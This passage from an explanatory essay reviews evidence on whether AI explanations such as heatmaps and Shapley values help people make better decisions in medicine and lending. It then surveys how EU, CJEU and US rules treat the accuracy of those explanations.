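Some ratings were more informative, because people who said the explanations had helped them understand the task tended to make smaller errors. But these ratings were more closely related to people's performance than to which explanations they received, so someone who was good at the task might give some credit even to an empty explanation. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, using the logic of a known benefits calculator, so the study shows that content matters but not that SHAP or Grad-CAM provides the right content.

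Doctors' enthusiasm for explanations is also a poor guide to whether explanations improve decisions. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that were presented with explanations.

### Where explanations have helped

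The Social Security explanations probably worked because they gave reasons that also applied to later cases. Someone who learns that people with long lives should claim late can use that rule without the AI. A heatmap shows only where to look, so the reader has to work out the rule. Fewer than half of Baer and colleagues' participants did so, even with perfect heatmaps. Haag excluded experiments that gave people explanations only after a task, so the 0.09 doesn't include this kind of learning.

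Explanations may also help when they make people compare alternatives. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 16 clinicians saw similar past cases and improved their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, 10 clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust more appropriate. Both studies aimed to discourage people from simply accepting the AI's answer, and were the two that reported a safety benefit.

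These results are promising, but they come from 26 clinicians. The largest study that the review cites in favour of such methods had 118 participants, none of them medical experts. They preferred counterfactual images to heatmaps and reported better understanding and more trust, but trust and satisfaction are weak evidence about decisions. Across all fields, Haag found no advantage for examples or counterfactuals, so it is too early to recommend an explanation just because it uses one of these formats.

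There is better evidence that plainly wrong explanations do harm. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that contradicted the pictures made people worse at identifying birds, especially those who knew little about them. In a similar experiment on architectural styles, wrong explanations also impaired people's later performance without the AI. But these explanations misdescribed the pictures, which people could see for themselves, rather than the model.

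### Whether a metric predicts the benefit

A computational metric could replace some trials if explanations with better scores reliably led to better decisions. Baer and colleagues summarise three image classification studies that tested for this link by comparing existing explanation methods. The first found no relationship between the metrics and how well people and the AI performed together. The second used forward simulation and found no clear link between faithfulness scores and how well people predicted the model's output, and on some of its datasets better scores went with worse predictions. In the third, computational metrics, tests of understanding and people's own ratings gave conflicting results about which of three saliency methods was best.

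These studies don't prove that faithfulness is irrelevant. The methods they compared also differed in how cluttered and complex their heatmaps looked, and their scores were often close. People can recognise many photographs without help, which leaves less for an explanation to improve.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven metrics for counterfactual explanations with people's ratings. They generated 85 counterfactuals for models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, and 167 people rated them for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. The metrics included how many features the counterfactual changed, how far it was from the original case, and how closely it resembled the training data. The metrics' correlations with the ratings were generally weak and varied between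 datasets. Using more metrics to predict the ratings did not reliably improve the predictions and often made them worse.

With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a metric only weakly related to human ratings would be of little practical use anyway, which is reasonable if the goal is to replace those ratings. But ratings may be the wrong target, because a metric could fail to predict which explanations people like and still predict which ones help them, as a measure of useful content would have done in the Social Security study. Liedeker and colleagues didn't test this, since their participants made no decisions with the explanations.

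The best evidence that correctness matters is still Baer and colleagues' experiment, because it changed the correctness of the heatmaps and kept their appearance the same. But they measured correctness by overlap with a region they had placed in the data, and an applied study has no such known correct region for its own model. They also measured people's predictions of what an AI would do, not decisions made with its help.

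To validate a deletion score in the same way, researchers would have to give people explanations of a real model that look similar but vary widely in score, then measure their decisions, including on cases the model gets wrong. Without such a result, a lender can use the score to argue that its explanations reflect the loan model, but it has no basis for predicting how many more bad refusals its officers will catch.

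## What untested explanations do to trust in deployed systems

Loan officers and doctors rarely see a deletion score or a trial result beside the explanations they are shown. They judge the system partly by whether the explanation looks sensible, and a false explanation can look more sensible than a true one. This could cause harm, but documented cases in deployed systems are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, and some common warnings rest only on argument so far.

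### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and can differ from reliance, which is behaviour. A loan officer may doubt a model and still follow it, because overruling it means writing to a manager. Another may praise the model in a survey but overrule it for every applicant they have met in person.

Attitudes towards a system matter most when an organisation is choosing one. Hospital managers often decide whether to buy a system before their staff have used it, so an attractive heatmap in a sales demonstration could influence their decision. After the purchase, the effect on patients depends on what staff do with each output.

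This limits what we can learn from the trials of explanations. In those trials, explanations had little effect on people's decisions about individual cases, but the trials started with a model that somebody had already chosen. An explanation that persuades a hospital to buy a faulty model can do harm without changing how any doctor responds to a particular scan.

### Unearned confidence

Experiments have shown that an explanation can make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a bail model that used race and gender, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. About one in ten of those who saw the model itself said yes, compared with most of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender. These explanations reproduced the model's outputs in more than 97% of cases, so measuring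 this agreement would not have exposed the problem.

Each group had only about ten people, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Participants' written answers also suggest that they were mainly looking for race and gender. All of them had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes. Most of those who saw the misleading versions still trusted the model, so a disclaimer under a heatmap may not achieve much either.

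The experiment measured stated trust rather than reliance, and its participants were law students rather than judges. Lakkaraju and Bastani also designed the explanations to mislead, whereas an untested explanation misleads only by accident. Such accidents may be fairly common, because a team that tries three explanation methods and publishes the most sensible-looking result is selecting for what readers want to see, even if nobody intends to deceive them.

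The closest evidence from practice is the survey in which most users of post hoc explanations found them helpful, although many had not known how to check them. Their confidence was at least partly unearned, but the survey doesn't show that it led anyone to deploy a faulty model.

### A sound model rejected

A bad explanation could also make people reject a good model, though so far this risk is supported mostly by argument. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) cites Grote and Berens's argument that doctors who can't evaluate a system's reasoning may defer to it uncritically or dismiss useful advice. Grote and Berens are concerned with opaque systems, but a misleading heatmap could plausibly lead to the same dismissal.

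Rejecting a useful model because of a faulty explanation could do serious harm. One study in the review tested a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays in Chinese township health centres. The model detected 70 of 76 cases, while local radiologists detected 25. It also raised 198 false alarms among 3,629 people without the disease, while the radiologists raised 25. If a faulty explanation method had highlighted patients' shoulders and the centres had switched the model off as a result, the radiologists alone would have missed 45 more cases than the model did, on these figures.

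Nothing like this happened in the study, which doesn't mention explanations. Wadie and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as very high. Real cases would be hard to find because a hospital that drops a system has little reason to publish why, and once the system is off, nobody records what it would have detected.

### Wrong advice after a refusal

A refused applicant may act on the lender's explanation without seeing the model. In the loan example, a letter based on the officer's false explanation would give high debt and short employment as the reasons. An applicant who can't pay off the debt soon might wait a year and apply again with a longer employment record. The score would be the same, because the model ignores employment.

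The letter would do a second kind of harm by leaving out the postcode, because applicants who didn't know the lender had used it would have no reason to complain about being judged by their neighbours.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer could not make sense of the refusal. The consumer-law post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the customer's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide meaningful information about how the assessment worked.

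That case shows the harm of an inadequate explanation, not of a plausible but false one. The harm of a false explanation follows from the arithmetic but is much harder to observe, because an applicant who follows bad advice and is refused again can't easily tell whether the advice was wrong or something else had changed.

### Faults that an audit misses

Adebayo and Muelly's experiments with misleading signals showed that an auditor who relies on explanations can miss a fault in the model. The bail experiment is also relevant because its participants were in effect deciding whether a model was fit to deploy.

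The loan example shows how a fault can go unnoticed even when no one is dishonest. If the lender compares each applicant with someone from the same postcode, the Shapley value for postcode is 0. An auditor who receives only the attributions will find nothing wrong, but an auditor who can run the model will find that changing the applicant's postcode lowers the score by 0.4.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a weaker version of this kind of access. Six more participants could ask for different explanations of the bail model, including ones that separated defendants by race and gender, and only one trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that auditors should be able to choose their own questions instead of receiving a finished explanation.

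Explanations can also cause false alarms. The closest thing to an observed case is ProPublica's finding that COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, is racially biased. Rudin disputes this finding, and outsiders can't settle the dispute by changing a defendant's race and rerunning the tool, because it is proprietary.

### How often explanations reach users

Few field studies look at explanations, which is one reason for the lack of observed harm. Wadie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of AI systems for imaging in settings outside specialist departments, such as mobile X-ray units, village clinics and general practices. The studies covered about 78,000 patients in 15 countries.

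| How far the study went with explanations | Studies (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Did not mention them | 15 |
| Used them, but did not report showing them to users | 3 |
| Showed them to users | 2 |
| Tested whether users understood them | 0 |
| Tested whether they affected decisions | 0 |

The review states that three studies used explanations only during development, but its table marks two of them as unclear on whether users saw the explanations. The 15 studies that don't mention displaying explanations are also ambiguous, because the review recorded only what the articles reported. Some of those systems may have displayed a heatmap that the article didn't mention.

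The two studies that did show explanations took place in the field. In India, radiologists saw heatmaps while screening 25,598 people for tuberculosis with mobile X-ray units. In rural Madagascar, health workers looking for parasitic worms saw boxes and confidence scores on microscope images from 113 people.

The Madagascar boxes are arguably not explanations in the sense used here. That system was an object detector, which normally outputs a box around each object it finds. The boxes showed the health workers what the model had detected, but not why. Without them, only one of the 20 studies clearly showed users a post hoc explanation.

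In 13 of the studies, people without specialist training took over tasks that specialists usually do. Six studies gave the exact length of the training, and the median was one hour. Someone with an hour's training probably depends more on the system than a radiologist does and is less able to recognise a strange heatmap. Testing explanations would be most informative with these users.

The review is narrow in scope and covers only articles in English. Explanations do reach doctors elsewhere. In one study, emergency physicians received Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work. Still, 12 of the 20 studies in the review used commercial products, so the missing tests aren't limited to early prototypes. None of the 20 measured whether patients were healthier as a result.

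Lending is even harder to assess from outside. Researchers at Wells Fargo have published a procedure for choosing refusal reasons by Shapley value, but that doesn't show how a bank chooses the reasons in its letters. The Austrian case became public only because a customer went to court.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include many AI medical devices, as well as systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Three of the Act's articles concern explanations, but none expressly requires evidence that an explanation is accurate.

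The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable". They must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to test it. *Article 13* does not require the same for explanations, so a provider could report a classifier's accuracy and supply a heatmap that nobody had tested.

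A regulator could object that an unfaithful heatmap doesn't help anyone interpret the output. Article 13 also requires the instructions to be "correct", so if the provider states in the manual that the heatmap shows what the model used, that must be true. Both readings of the article are reasonable, but they let the provider decide what evidence is enough.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output and overrule it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article therefore covers reliance as well as explanation, but it doesn't specify a trial to show that an explanation helps people catch errors.

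Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices. One reason given in the amendment is that technical standards were delayed. Those standards might eventually include a test of explanations, but the Act doesn't require them to.

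Many existing systems may avoid the requirements for longer. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged could therefore use it for years without having to meet Article 13.

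Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, describes the conditions. The decision must be based on a high-risk system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

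The right covers only systems in Annex III, so it is more useful to a refused loan applicant than to most patients. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides such a right. It may mainly be useful in practice when an officer makes the final decision with a model's help, because the older data protection rules focus on automated decisions.

The starting date of Article 86 is open to dispute. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right before then.

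BEUC wants official guidelines that link the right to an explanation with the right to complain, so that people could obtain an explanation and take any problem it reveals to a regulator. This would work for the loan applicant only if the explanation were true. If the letter wrongly gave employment as the reason, the applicant would see nothing to complain about. BEUC's recommendations don't include a check on accuracy.

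The amended Act lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order companies to give it access to their systems as well as explanations of them. With access, the office could check an explanation itself by changing an input and observing the result. But this power mainly applies to systems built on a company's own general-purpose models and systems within very large online platforms, so it probably won't cover an ordinary lender's scoring model.

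### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the Austrian credit case, C-203/22, in February 2025 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. According to the summary in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Providing only an algorithm isn't enough.

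The words "actually applied" in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) go further than anything in the three AI Act articles. They require a true explanation, which rules out the officer's, however clear it is, because the model doesn't use employment. The Court's summary doesn't prescribe a test for whether an explanation is true, although the headnote lists verifying the accuracy of the information among the subjects of the case.

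The Court suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For the loan applicant, that might be "with low debt, your score would have been 0.4 and we would have approved the loan". The lender can verify this by running the model once. A list of Shapley values is harder to verify because the numbers depend on the reference values as well as the model.

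Companies can't refuse to explain just because the method is a trade secret. They have to give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. To check the letter, a regulator would need the loan formula, not just a written description of the model.

This ruling interprets the current GDPR, which may change. Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* in August that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament.

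### US rules on credit and medical devices

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific main reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which sets this rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". A lender would therefore break the rule if its letter gave employment as a reason but its model ignored employment.

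The regulation doesn't specify how a lender should check the reasons it gives. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau came closer to requiring a test when it issued guidance that lenders using post hoc explanations must be able to validate the accuracy of those explanations. Most applied studies fail to meet almost the same requirement. But guidance is weaker than a regulation and easier for an agency to withdraw.

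For medical devices, Wadie and colleagues describe a gap between what regulators expect and what the 20 imaging studies did. They cite a 2021 action plan from the Food and Drug Administration, which emphasised transparency, and a 2024 document that defined explainability as the degree to which people can understand a system's logic. These documents encourage explanations, but a definition of explainability doesn't require companies to test them, so the gap in legal duties may be smaller than the review suggests.

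The review also cites the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some decision support software from device regulation, but only if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This gives companies a reason to provide explanations, but the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a tumour classifier can't benefit. Lago and colleagues at the FDA have proposed ways to test explanations for medical devices, but their framework is research and isn't required for approval.

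| Rule | Does it require an explanation? | Does it require evidence that the explanation is accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, enough information to interpret the output | No express requirement |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Indirectly, through human oversight | No express requirement |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, if an affected person asks | No express requirement |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Yes | The explanation must be true, but the Court's summary sets no test |
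| US credit refusals | Yes, the main reasons | The reasons must be accurate, but the regulation sets no test |
| FDA documents on AI devices | They encourage transparency | No general requirement |

### Supervisors, standards and reporting checklists

Financial supervisors have discussed the problem without imposing a test. In 2025, the Financial Stability Institute, which supports bank and insurance supervisors, published a paper on how regulators could handle AI explainability. It covers the weaknesses of common explanation methods, including their potential to mislead, and offers supervisors options that are not binding on banks.

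International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification on explainability, describes approaches to making systems easier to understand and helps organisations choose one, but it doesn't certify that a particular heatmap matches a particular model.

Medical journals can influence applied studies more directly, because many ask authors to follow a reporting checklist. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies of clinical prediction models. It has detailed items on how researchers built the model and measured its performance, but no separate item on whether an explanation is accurate. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early tests of AI systems in live clinical care. It calls for reporting how often users agreed with the system, which is useful evidence about reliance, but it doesn't call for a faithfulness test.

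Under the 2020 version of CLAIM, a checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging, authors should describe their methods for explaining the model, such as saliency maps, and how they validated those methods. This closely fits the typical Grad-CAM paper. However, the checklist only covers reporting. An author could truthfully answer that they validated the method by looking at a few heatmaps, and the journal would have to decide whether that was good enough. Six years after this version of CLAIM, the brain tumour study by Alkharaan and colleagues still used a few chosen heatmaps to support its claim about what the network had learned.
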